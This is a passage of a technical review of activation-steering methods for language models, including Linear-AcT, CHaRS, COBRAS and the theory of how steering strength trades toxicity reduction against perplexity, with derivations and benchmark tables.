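Weighting the examples does more harm than good with Linear-AcT. On Gemma 2, concepts appear slightly more often, but perplexity is above 1,000. On Llama 3.2, the concept disappears and the model can no longer predict text. With LinEAS, weighting lowers toxicity with almost no downside. The gain is small on these prompts but larger in the paper's main toxicity test, where the toxic share on Gemma 2 fell from 9.5 to 1.8 percent. On TruthfulQA with 32 pairs of examples, weighting raised the probability of true answers on Gemma 2 from 39.6 to 45.9 percent for Linear-AcT and from 34.8 to 37.0 percent for LinEAS.

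How much of this requires influence functions is still unknown. Ranking texts by how far their hidden states lie along a difference of means takes less compute, but this ranking agreed only weakly to moderately with the influence scores. That doesn't show which ranking makes better weights, and Dixon and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work.

Their unweighted results also qualify the original claims for AcT. A strength of 1 again put the concept into most of Gemma 2's sentences, but it almost tripled perplexity on Wikipedia text and lowered the MMLU score by eight points. For this task, the first AcT paper reported only the perplexity of the output. On Llama 3.2, the same strength produced the concept in a quarter of the sentences.

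### Correlations between coordinates

Separate maps cannot correct a difference that lies only in how coordinates combine. Suppose the source states are (−1,−1) and (1,1), and the target states are (−1,1) and (1,−1). Each coordinate takes the values −1 and 1 in both sets, so AcT fits a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 for each coordinate and changes nothing, although the two sets share no states. Scaling coordinates by positive factors and shifting them never changes the correlation between them. The Gaussian transport map can change it because its matrix mixes coordinates.

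Fitting a separate slope for each coordinate can also change directions that should stay the same. Suppose the source has variance 1 in every direction, and the target has variance 4 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Each coordinate of the target then has variance 2.5, so the coordinate-wise map stretches both axes and produces a round cloud with variance 2.5 in every direction. This cloud is too narrow along the diagonal and too wide across it. A pure shift avoids this error because its separate intercepts together form exactly the difference of means, so treating the coordinates one at a time doesn't change the Mean-AcT map.

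Rodríguez and colleagues say they treat coordinates as independent to save computation and memory, and they leave joint distributions to future work. Neither they nor the LinEAS paper include the Gaussian map as a baseline, so it is unknown how much ignoring correlations hurts performance in practice. The effect may be small for toxicity, where even separate slopes added nothing to the shift. Using a straight line also assumes that each coordinate's values form a single peak, which they report is mostly true. But states can form clusters in many dimensions even when every coordinate looks single-peaked on its own, and a map that handles coordinates one by one cannot identify which cluster a state belongs to.

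## Splitting an attribute into clusters and transporting between them

Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenities and attacks on ethnic or religious groups. Their hidden states may lie in different regions, but a single vector moves them all the same way. In March 2026, Abdullaev and colleagues proposed Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering (CHaRS), which splits both sets of examples into clusters, pairs the clusters by optimal transport, and moves each hidden state mainly according to the source clusters nearest to it.

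There is little direct evidence that toxic text forms such regions. Abdullaev and colleagues show clusters in the hidden states of harmful instructions, which are a different kind of text. Makarov, who tested the method in October 2026, points out this lack of evidence but doesn't provide any. Instead, he compares the resulting maps with a difference of means.

### From clusters to a steering map

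CHaRS treats each set as a mixture of several Gaussians instead of one. Every pair of a source and a target cluster then has its own affine transport map, and the full method would blend these maps. But each cluster would need its own covariance matrix, and a cluster has even fewer examples than the whole set. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore assume that paired clusters have the same covariance, which reduces each affine map to a shift from one cluster's mean to the other's. The procedure then has four steps:

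1. Split the source set into $k$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups each point with the nearest of $k$ centres. Call the cluster means $a_i$ and their shares of the points $p_i$. Do the same for the target set, with means $b_j$ and shares $q_j$.
2. Find a plan $\pi$, a table whose entry $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of mass that goes from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. Row $i$ must add up to $p_i$ and column $j$ to $q_j$.
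3. Compute each source cluster's displacement, from its own mean to the average of the target means it is sent to:
$$D_i=\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,b_j-a_i.$$
4. During generation, add a mixture of these displacements to each hidden state, with more weight on nearby clusters.

The plan in step 2 minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij}.$$

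The first sum is the usual transport cost. The second is lowest when the mass is spread evenly, so $\varepsilon$ controls how concentrated the plan is. With a small $\varepsilon$, each source cluster sends its mass to a few nearby target clusters, while a very large $\varepsilon$ spreads it over all target clusters in proportion to their sizes. The entropy term also makes the plan quick to compute with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which starts from a table with entries $e^{-\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2/\varepsilon}$ and rescales its rows and columns in turn until both have the right sums.

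For step 4, the released code uses the weights

$$w_i(h)=\frac{p_i\,e^{-\lVert h-a_i\rVert^2/(\sigma m)}}{\sum_l p_l\,e^{-\lVert h-a_l\rVert^2/(\sigma m)}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha\sum_i w_i(h)\,D_i,$$

where $m$ is the median of the squared distances from $h$ to the source clusters. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly a cluster's influence falls with distance.

Suppose the source clusters lie at 0 and 4, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and the target clusters at 2 and 10, with equal shares. The cheapest plan sends half of all mass from 0 to 2, a quarter from 0 to 10, and the last quarter from 4 to 10. The cluster at 0 therefore has an average destination of (½·2 + ¼·10)/¾ = 4.67, so its displacement is 4.67. The cluster at 4 moves by 6. Other plans give other displacements:

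| Plan | Displacement of the cluster at 0 | Displacement of the cluster at 4 | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 4.67 | 6 | 5 |
| Entropic, $\varepsilon=20$ | 4.85 | 5.45 | 5 |
| Fully spread out | 6 | 2 | 5 |

### Why the displacements average to the difference of means

The last column is the same in every row because the plan has no effect on it. The source mean is 1 and the target mean is 6, so 5 is the difference of means. Makarov proves that this holds for any clusters and any plan with the right row and column sums. Multiplying each displacement by its cluster's share cancels the division by $p_i$:

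$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_i\sum_j\pi_{ij}b_j-\sum_i p_ia_i=\sum_j q_jb_j-\sum_i p_ia_i=\mu_T-\mu_S.$$

The middle step holds because column $j$ of the plan sums to $q_j$. The last step holds because the average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the whole set.

Writing $v$ for the difference of means, it follows that the change to a hidden state at a strength of 1 differs from $v$ by

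$$\sum_i w_i(h)D_i-v=\sum_i\big(w_i(h)-p_i\big)D_i.$$

A clustered map can therefore differ from a difference of means only for hidden states whose weights differ from the cluster shares. In the example, with $\sigma=1$, a state at 3 is close to the cluster at 4 and moves by almost exactly 6. A state at 2 is equally far from both clusters, so its weights equal the shares and it moves by 5.

In many dimensions, a state can easily be almost equally far from every cluster. If we add a second coordinate to the example and put both source clusters at 0 on it, a state at (3,10) has squared distances of 109 and 101 to the clusters, instead of 9 and 1. The weights are now close to the shares, and the state moves by 5.02.

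### CHaRS and the missing baseline

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on toxicity with the same kind of experiment as the AcT papers, using Linear-AcT as the baseline. They also tested a variant, CHaRS-PCT, that keeps only the main directions in which the cluster-to-cluster shifts vary around their average. This average is the difference of means, by the identity above, so keeping none of these directions would leave ordinary steering with one vector.

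| Model | Method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (Llama 3) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 2.93% | 10.8% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.6% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.6% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CHaRS-PCT | 0.57% | 3.5% | 15.17 | 50.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 4.80% | 14.6% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.7% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
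| Llama 3 8B | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.8% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CHaRS-PCT | 1.17% | 4.5% | 9.79 | 64.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 3.43% | 10.3% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.1% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CHaRS | 1.03% | 5.0% | 10.61 | 73.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CHaRS-PCT | 1.07% | 4.4% | 10.51 | 73.3% |

CHaRS leaves less toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models. The difference is small on Gemma 2, where the classifier flags about five continuations in a thousand as toxic instead of seven. CHaRS also has slightly higher perplexity on Wikipedia and a slightly lower MMLU score on every model, although Abdullaev and colleagues write that it doesn't degrade general language ability relative to Linear-AcT or the unsteered model. It may simply steer more strongly than Linear-AcT, which would explain both the lower toxicity and the slightly worse perplexity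 and MMLU scores.

The toxicity experiments also have no difference-of-means baseline, and Mean-AcT matched Linear-AcT on toxicity in the original AcT experiments. So an advantage over Linear-AcT doesn't show that clusters help.

### Eight tests of equivalence

Makarov ran the missing comparison on two base models with about two billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. He fitted every map on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless online comments. The models then continued 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that were at least fairly toxic, always taking the most probable next token. The classifier toxic-bert estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, and a separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, measured its perplexity.

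For the main test, Makarov used the original CHaRS code to steer at every layer and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, which adds a difference of means at the same places. Finding no significant difference would prove little, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one, so he used equivalence tests. These require the 90 percent interval for the difference to lie entirely inside a margin chosen in advance. His margins were 10 percent for toxicity and 2 percent for perplexity.

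| Model | Strength | Toxicity, CHaRS relative to Mean-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS relative to Mean-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| Gemma | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite | 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite | 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

All eight tests showed equivalence. Makarov also steered a single layer in the middle of each network, again with the CHaRS code's settings. At a strength of 2, about half of the continuations were identical to those from the difference of means.

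This happens because the CHaRS code averages each comment's hidden states before clustering, so its four clusters are groups of whole comments. These averages lie close together, but the map later steers single tokens, which lie far from all of them, like the state at (3,10). A typical token's weights differ from the cluster shares by only about 2 percent, and the average change differs from the difference of means by at most 2.7 percent of its length.

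The result is strong evidence that, on these two models, CHaRS in its published form does not improve on a difference of means for toxicity. It doesn't directly contradict the larger gains over Linear-AcT on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, because Makarov did not test those models. He also fitted each method only once. In his runs, steering every layer of Gemma raised perplexity by 24 to 26 percent, compared with the published 1.5 to 7.2 percent, but he measured perplexity on different text, which may explain some of the gap.

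### A map that treats tokens differently

The identity also shows that clusters would matter only if the weights depended much more on the hidden state. The bandwidth $\sigma$ limits this dependence. At least half of the clusters are no farther from a state than the median distance, so the exponential factor for each of them lies between $e^{-1/\sigma}$ and 1. Distance can therefore favour one of these clusters over another by a factor of at most $e^{1/\sigma}$, which is about 2.7 at the default $\sigma=1$ and about 22,000 at $\sigma=0.1$.

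Makarov's selective map uses $\sigma=0.1$, a sharp transport plan and 32 clusters of individual tokens, with about 30,000 tokens per set. He steered the middle layer and compared the map with a difference of means fitted on the same tokens. At a strength of 3, the difference of means removed 85 percent of the toxicity on Gemma and 76 percent on Granite. The selective map left 37 to 39 percent less toxicity than the difference of means did on Gemma and 51 to 61 percent less on Granite, depending on the random start of the clustering. In the main run, the number of continuations that toxic-bert classified as more likely toxic than not fell from 50 to 26 of 3,000 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

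#### Comparing at equal strength and at matched toxicity

At equal strength, this gain comes with higher perplexity. The selective map's median perplexity on Granite was 17 percent higher than that of the difference of means. On harmless prompts, it raised perplexity over the unsteered model by 25 percent on Gemma and 37 percent on Granite, compared with 23 and 28 percent for the difference of means.

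But equal strength is a poor basis for comparison, because the difference of means can also reduce toxicity further at a higher strength. Makarov therefore ran the difference of means at strengths up to 6, plotted perplexity against toxicity, and read off its perplexity at the toxicity the selective map had reached. To match the selective map at strength 3, the difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite. At matched toxicity, the selective map's perplexity was 7.2 percent lower on Gemma and 12.5 percent lower on Granite.

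The next table gives both comparisons for four clustered maps, each relative to a difference of means. Negative numbers favour the clustered map.

| Map | Strength | Gemma: toxicity at equal strength | Gemma: perplexity at matched toxicity | Granite: toxicity at equal strength | Granite: perplexity at matched toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | 2 | +5% | +0.4% | +1% | +0.2% |
| CHaRS defaults | 3 | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
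| Selective, 32 clusters | 2 | −16% | −3.4% | −29% | −7.2% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | 3 | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | 2 | −16% | −2.2% | −1% | −2.0% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | 3 | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant | 2 | −22% | −1.8% | −14% | −2.2% |
| Nearly constant | 3 | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

At a strength of 1, the selective map's advantage was only 4 to 6 percent and not statistically significant. So the gain appears only under strong steering, where steering with the difference of means has already raised median perplexity by a third.

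#### Other classifiers see a smaller gain

The comments used to fit the maps come from the collection that toxic-bert was trained on, so the maps may have learned to remove what this particular classifier detects. Makarov rescored the continuations with a classifier of offensive tweets and one trained on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech.

On Granite, both confirm the advantage at a strength of 3, with 18 percent less offensive language and 56 percent less toxicity by the ToxiGen classifier. On Gemma, the figures are 9 and 21 percent, and only the 9 percent is statistically significant. Makarov suspects that the advantage on Gemma comes largely from a reduction in profanity and slurs. The perplexity gain was about half as large when he matched toxicity using scores from JEV, a commercial model he used as another judge, instead of toxic-bert's.

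The gain is also uneven across prompts. At a strength of 2 on Granite, the selective map lowered the toxicity score by more than 0.05 for 10 percent of prompts and raised it by more than 0.05 for 7 percent. Where it helps, it often replaces a single word. Given a prompt in which someone calls Ryan "a complete idiot", Gemma repeated the insult with the difference of means but called him "not a very good candidate" with the selective map.

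#### A nearly constant map does almost as well on Gemma

The last map in the table tests whether the benefit comes from treating tokens differently. It uses the same 32 clusters and plan, but with a very wide bandwidth and without the cluster shares in the weights. Every cluster then counts about equally, so every token gets nearly the same push. In the small example, this push would be the plain average of 4.67 and 6, which is 5.33 instead of 5. On the real models, it is 4 to 10 percent longer than the difference of means along the same direction, and it points slightly sideways.

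This single vector left about 30 percent less toxicity than the difference of means at a strength of 3. On Gemma, the selective map was not significantly better than this vector at equal strength, although it was more fluent at matched toxicity. On Granite, the selective map removed considerably more toxicity. Makarov draws no firm conclusion because the two maps differ in both bandwidth and their use of cluster shares. He did not test the most direct control, a constant vector equal to the selective map's average push.

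Equal weights probably help by giving the small profane clusters more influence on the vector. Most of the largest clusters contain function words such as "the" and "of", while the clusters with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated symbols. The token clusters also don't fit the original premise very well, because they mostly reflect a word's role in the sentence, not whether the comment is an insult or a threat.

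The selective map doesn't push toxic words much harder either. Along the difference of means, it moves words typical of toxic comments only 1 to 6 percent farther than the plain vector does, and it moves function words and punctuation 11 to 17 percent less. It also moves each token sideways in its own direction, by 30 to 40 percent of the length of the difference of means. Makarov did not remove these parts one at a time, so it is unclear which of them reduces toxicity.

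#### A blurred plan destroys the text

The entropy term matters once the routing is narrow. With $\varepsilon$ set to the median transport cost, as in the CHaRS code, the selective map reduced the output to repeated fragments at a strength of 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences in a continuation fell from about 0.9 to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. As in earlier experiments with repetitive text, perplexity did not reflect the problem. On Gemma, it fell from 7.0 to 6.5 as the strength rose from 2 to 3, even though the text got worse.

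The small example suggests a reason. Its fully spread-out plan moves the cluster at 0 by 6 and the cluster at 4 by 2, so both end up at 6. Narrow routing then pushes every token toward the same point, erasing much of the difference between tokens. At strengths above 1, tokens overshoot that point. Makarov offers a similar explanation but has not tested it. With $\varepsilon$ at a tenth or a hundredth of the median cost, text steered with the selective map was no more repetitive than text steered with the difference of means.

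It is also unclear whether optimal transport is needed, because Makarov compared the sharp plan only with a blurred one, not with simpler ways of pairing the same clusters, such as sending each source cluster to the nearest target cluster.

### Steering a quantized model

Developers often quantize a model before deploying it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes the hidden states, so a map fitted on the original model might no longer work. Makarov tested two common formats, INT8, which uses eight bits per weight, and NF4, which uses four.

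INT8 changed the average hidden states of the fitting texts by 2 to 3 percent and had no significant effect on toxicity. NF4 changed them by 7 to 11 percent. It also made the unsteered models more toxic, by 12 percent on Granite and 8 percent on Gemma, although the increase on Gemma was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

At a strength of 3, the selective map still removed 88 to 92 percent of the quantized models' toxicity. Its advantage over the difference of means survived too:

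| Model version | How the map was fitted | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | On the same model | −39% | −61% |
| INT8 | On the full-precision model | −29% | −60% |
| NF4 | On the full-precision model | −46% | −56% |
| NF4 | On the quantized model | −36% | −57% |

Refitting the selective map on the NF4 model did not significantly reduce toxicity. The intervals are consistent with a reduction of at most 14 percent of the toxicity that remains after steering with the difference of means. A developer can therefore probably fit a map once and reuse it after quantization.

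The averaging identity helps explain this stability. When the weights include the cluster shares, a map's average push tracks the difference of means, and with the default bandwidth NF4 changed both by about the same amount, 11 to 13 percent. Without the shares, the average push is not constrained in this way, and just restarting the clustering from another random seed changed it by 12 to 29 percent.

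The experiments are limited to two models small enough to fit on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and Makarov chose the settings partly from trial runs on the same prompts he later used for evaluation. Always selecting the most probable token also tends to produce loops, so some of the reduction in toxicity may come from breaking loops on a toxic phrase.

### COBRAS: steering along a sphere

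COBRAS, a method from July 2026, makes the steering direction depend on the hidden state without forming clusters. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) observe that the hidden states at a given layer have nearly the same length. On the four models they studied, the standard deviation of the length was 2.5 to 7.3 percent of its mean. COBRAS therefore treats hidden states as points on a sphere. It changes only their direction and restores the original length afterwards.

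The mathematical starting point is a Schrödinger bridge. Among all random motions on the sphere that start with the distribution of the source set and end with that of the target set, the bridge is the one closest to undirected random motion. For two finite sets of examples, this reduces to an entropic transport plan, which Sinkhorn's algorithm can compute. The plan links individual hidden states instead of clusters, and the transport cost for each pair is the squared angle between them.

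To steer a new hidden state, COBRAS computes an average direction toward the target examples and subtracts an average direction toward the source examples. Both averages give more weight to examples near the current state and to those that the plan links with nearby examples from the other set. COBRAS then moves the state a short way along the sphere in the resulting direction and repeats the calculation from the new position. These steps don't require a backward pass through the model.

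Two factors reduce the length of the steps. One depends on the angle between the hidden state and the difference of means $\mu$, scaled to length 1:

$$s(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa\cos(h,\mu)}}.$$

It shrinks as the state comes to point in the desired direction, and $\kappa$ controls how quickly. The other factor, the support gate, weakens steering for prompts that don't resemble the examples. It ranks the prompt's last hidden state against a set of reference prompts by how well the examples cover it. If the gate starts to act at the 90th percentile, for example, it halves the steering strength for a prompt that is less well covered than 95 percent of the reference prompts, and turns steering off for one that is less well covered than all of them.

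Dalili and colleagues measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts with the Perspective classifier. Each cell in the table gives the toxicity score and then the perplexity of the output. SphericalSteer is another method that moves hidden states along a sphere.

| Method | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.255 / 15.4 | 0.207 / 18.5 | 0.218 / 18.6 | 0.194 / 22.2 |
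| Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.076 / 75.6 | 0.167 / 18.9 | 0.152 / 19.6 | 0.119 / 28.2 |
| Gaussian transport map (MiMiC) | 0.240 / 15.0 | 0.192 / 18.9 | 0.198 / 18.7 | 0.176 / 21.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.240 / 16.1 | 0.189 / 18.8 | 0.199 / 18.5 | 0.181 / 22.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.147 / 21.5 | 0.099 / 21.3 | 0.123 / 23.0 | 0.129 / 68.5 |
| COBRAS | 0.138 / 15.3 | 0.096 / 20.6 | 0.107 / 20.1 | 0.114 / 23.8 |

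COBRAS cuts toxicity by 41 to 54 percent and has the lowest toxicity score on three of the four models. On Falcon, Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses a fixed vector, reduces toxicity more but raises perplexity fivefold.

On Qwen, COBRAS and the fixed vector reach almost the same toxicity, but COBRAS has clearly lower perplexity. The results on Mistral and Llama are harder to interpret because COBRAS has lower toxicity than the fixed vector but higher perplexity, and a stronger fixed vector might have matched it on both. Only a comparison at matched toxicity, like Makarov's, could test this. The baselines do not include CHaRS.

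The support gate may be useful apart from the rest of the method. Dalili and colleagues fitted COBRAS and three other methods on TruthfulQA and gave all four a simpler gate based on distances to the nearest source examples. On Llama 3.1, this kept every method's scores on mathematics problems and MMLU close to those of the unsteered model, so much of the protection on unrelated tasks comes from the gate and not from the bridge. The gate also lowered scores on the combined measure of truthful and informative answers by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points. COBRAS still scored highest on that measure, at 63.6 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for SphericalSteer.

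COBRAS compares each new hidden state with all stored examples, which slows generation more than adding a vector does. The measured overhead was 32 percent. Using a quarter of the examples and only two steps per token reduced it to 7 percent but lowered the combined truthfulness score by 1.8 points.

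## How steering strength trades the attribute against prediction quality

Makarov's experiments showed how much a comparison between steering methods can depend on the steering strength, which researchers mostly choose by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out the effect of the strength in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, steering with a difference of means multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends exponentially on the strength. The paper's results on single tokens, on the attribute as a whole and on prediction quality all follow from this.

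### A simplified language model

The vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each attribute. In one example, the groups are three lowercase letters, three uppercase letters and three Greek letters. A context, meaning the text before the next token, contains tokens from only one group, but the next token can come from any group. Each token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all others.

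The model stores one freely chosen vector $h$ for each context, multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and takes the softmax. This is the last step of a transformer, without the attention or the stack of layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. This assumption is realistic for such a small problem. When they trained a model of this kind, its loss reached 1.3318, compared with a lowest possible value of 1.3317.

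The rest is less realistic, as they acknowledge. Real contexts mix several attributes, and an abstract attribute such as dishonesty has no fixed list of words.

### How steering reweights every token

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to $h$ before the multiplication by $W$. Because $v$ is a difference of means, each token's score changes by $\alpha$ times the difference between its average score over the target contexts and its average score over the source contexts. A score is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens in that context. The softmax function ignores such constants, so the change that matters is $\alpha M(z)$, with

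$$M(z)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{c\in P}\log p(z\mid c)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\log p(z\mid c),$$

where $P$ is the target set and $N$ the source set. Exponentiating the new scores and rescaling them to sum to one gives

$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

A token with $M(z)=1$ has a geometric mean probability about 2.7 times as high after target contexts as after source contexts. $M$ depends on the two example sets but not on the text being written, so steering multiplies a token's probability by the same factor in every context before rescaling.

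The source set determines which tokens steering suppresses. If the target is lowercase and the source set contains only uppercase contexts, the uppercase letters have negative $M$, while the Greek letters have zero $M$ and lose probability only when other tokens gain it.

The formula resembles the mixture in Plug and Play Language Models, which multiplied powers of the steered and unsteered distributions. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture as a training goal. At half strength, each token's log-probability should lie halfway between its values with and without full steering, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

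Now take a context with three possible next tokens, whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and whose values of $M$ are 2, 1 and −1. The first two tokens belong to the attribute. A strength of 1 multiplies the three probabilities by $e^2$, $e$ and $e^{-1}$, which gives 0.739, 0.544 and 0.258. Dividing each by their sum, 1.540, gives the fourth row of the table.

| Strength | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Attribute in total | Rise in cross-entropy | Quadratic estimate |
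|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.55 | 2.42 |

### Single tokens rise and then fall

The second token belongs to the attribute, yet its probability falls between strengths of 1 and 2. The derivative of the formula explains why:

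$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(z\mid c)=p_\alpha(z\mid c)\,\big(M(z)-\bar M_\alpha\big),$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the steered distribution. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above this average. But the average itself keeps rising with the strength, because its derivative is the variance of $M$. In the example it starts at −0.3 and reaches 1 at a strength of about 0.88. There the second token peaks at 0.36, and from then on it loses probability to the first.

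Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token follows this pattern. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest $M$, which always gain, and those with the lowest, which always lose. Tokens that don't belong to the attribute reach their peak before those that do. The researchers conclude that there should be a useful middle range in which the attribute's words have gained but no single word dominates. The peaks also depend on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

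As steering strength increases, the word most distinctive of the target set eventually becomes the most probable, however rare it is. If "ecstatic" is a thousand times as frequent in joyful texts as in others, and "good" only twice as frequent, a high strength will favour "ecstatic" even where "good" fits better. Since steering applies the same factor at every step, it keeps favouring the same word, which probably contributes to the repetitive text that many methods produce at high strengths.

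Measurements on GPT-2-XL are roughly consistent with this. Turner and colleagues calculated how their wedding vector changed the average log-probability of each token that occurred more than 20 times in 500 web documents. For most tokens the changes followed a bell curve, but a smaller set gained far more than that curve would allow. Large losses were rarer.

### The attribute's total probability follows a sigmoid

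Let $F$ be the combined probability of all tokens that belong to the attribute. Adding up their derivatives gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{F}{1-F}=\bar M_{\text{in}}-\bar M_{\text{out}},$$

the average $M$ inside the attribute minus the average outside it. This difference is always positive, so more strength always means more of the attribute. If the difference were constant, $F$ would be an exact sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0, steepest at one half and flat again near 1. In the example it lies between 2 and 3, so the curve is a slightly distorted sigmoid.

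An attribute whose tokens have the lowest values of $M$ becomes steadily less likely as steering strength increases. An attribute with intermediate values may become more likely at first, but its probability goes to zero at both large positive and large negative strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that this probability returns to its unsteered value, but their formula gives a limit of zero.

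Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, arrived at a sigmoid by another route. They treat steering as a change in how probable a concept is to begin with, and examples in the prompt as evidence for it. With $m$ for the steering strength and $N$ for the number of examples, the log-odds of the behaviour are

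$$a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\delta},$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fitted constants. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five character traits and beliefs, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. On held-out strengths, the predicted probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.98.

Because the two terms add up, steering can replace some of the examples in a prompt. Near the midpoint of the sigmoid, a small change in either can flip the model's behaviour. But the formula holds only for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. It also describes averages over many questions better than individual answers. On a small Phi-4 model, steering had no clear effect.

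### Cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength

To measure prediction quality, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy on the training text. For a single context, the reweighting formula gives a rise of

$$\log\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}-\alpha\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,M(z).$$

In the example, at a strength of 1, this is $\log 1.540+0.3=0.73$ nats, the unit that belongs to natural logarithms. Perplexity therefore roughly doubles. Near zero, the rise is approximately

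$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ under the unsteered probabilities in that context. With one context and a variance of 1.21, the estimate at a strength of 1 is 0.61 nats, somewhat below the exact value. At −1 the estimate is also 0.61, but the exact value is only 0.39, because the token that gains is already the most probable one.

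A weak push therefore raises the attribute's probability with little damage to prediction, because the probability at first grows in proportion to the strength while the loss grows with its square. In the example, a strength of 0.1 raises the probability from 30 to 35 percent and cross-entropy by only 0.006 nats. Going from 1 to 2 adds about 15 percentage points and another 1.8 nats. A weak push hardly changes the probability of an attribute that starts out very improbable, because the sigmoid is flat there.

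Taimeskhanov and colleagues believe that theirs is the first theoretical characterisation of how a performance measure changes with the steering strength. But Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already derived bounds with much the same shape. They measure alignment as the probability of desired answers minus that of undesired ones, and show that it stays above a curve of the form $\tanh(kr+k_0)$, a sigmoid between −1 and 1, where $r$ is the strength. The probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question stays, with high probability, below

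$$\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,c\,\big(1+\tfrac12 s^2r^2\big)}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability without steering, $c$ is at most 1 and measures how tight the bound is, and $s$ determines how fast the bound falls as steering strength increases. With $P_0=0.8$, $c=1$ and $s=0.5$, the bound is 0.78 at a strength of 1 and 0.57 at a strength of 4.

These are bounds, and they rest on a different assumption, that a steering vector acts like random noise on unrelated questions. Wolf and colleagues tested them on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B, with vectors for harmful and racist behaviour and their opposites. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the behaviour, while the probability of correct answers in three MMLU subjects fell only moderately. Scores on the programming test HumanEval also peaked near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola. The experiments support the shape of the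 curves better than their size, because matching the measured alignment required a slope $k$ of 0.5 to 3, while direct measurements in the last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4.

### At very large strengths the prompt stops mattering

In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps growing with the strength, by nearly 2.3 nats per unit in the example. In a real transformer it levels off because of normalisation. Before each attention and feed-forward step, and again before the final scores, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size, often by

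$$\mathrm{LN}(h)=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\odot g,$$

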